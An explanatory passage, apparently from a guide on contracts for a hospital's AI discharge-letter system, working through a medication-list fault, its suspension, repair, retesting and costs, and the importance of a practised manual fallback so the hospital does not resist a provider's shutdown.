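| Payment for extra staff time once either the provider or a reviewer confirms a fault | Covers manual work until a repaired version passes agreed tests | Provider saves nothing by leaving the fault in place |
| Tested manual fallback | Patients can still go home safely | Hospital has less reason to resist a shutdown |

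Forty days after the launch, a pharmacist notices that some medication lists omit an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner. She phones the provider at 9 a.m. The provider reproduces the fault by noon and, an hour later, disables medication lists for every customer on that version. The model keeps drafting letters, but doctors now write the lists themselves. At six minutes per patient, writing the lists takes 20 staff hours a day.

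The hospital also has to check up to 8,000 lists that it has already sent out, because the provider's correction doesn't help patients who have already gone home with the wrong instructions. The contract should therefore require both companies to keep the records needed for this check.

Ten days later the provider supplies a repaired version. The hospital tests it on old cases, then on one ward, and restores the function everywhere after another ten days. The provider pays for the 400 hours of extra work, which cost $24,000 at $60 an hour. The agreed tests must have a deadline. They must also cover the whole letter, not only the missing instruction, because retraining may have introduced other errors. If the software counts as a medical device, the provider may also need the regulator's approval, unless an existing change control plan covers the repair.

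If the provider simply wants the computing capacity back on day 100, it must wait until the six months are up or pay the $90,000. If it uses the emergency right instead, it risks owing the same amount after the review.

The fallback is the contract term most likely to weaken over time. Staff who have not written a medication list by hand for a year will be slow and may make mistakes of their own, so the hospital should practise working without the model every few months. If the hospital can't manage for a day without the model, it will have good reason to fight a shutdown, whatever it agreed to in the contract.
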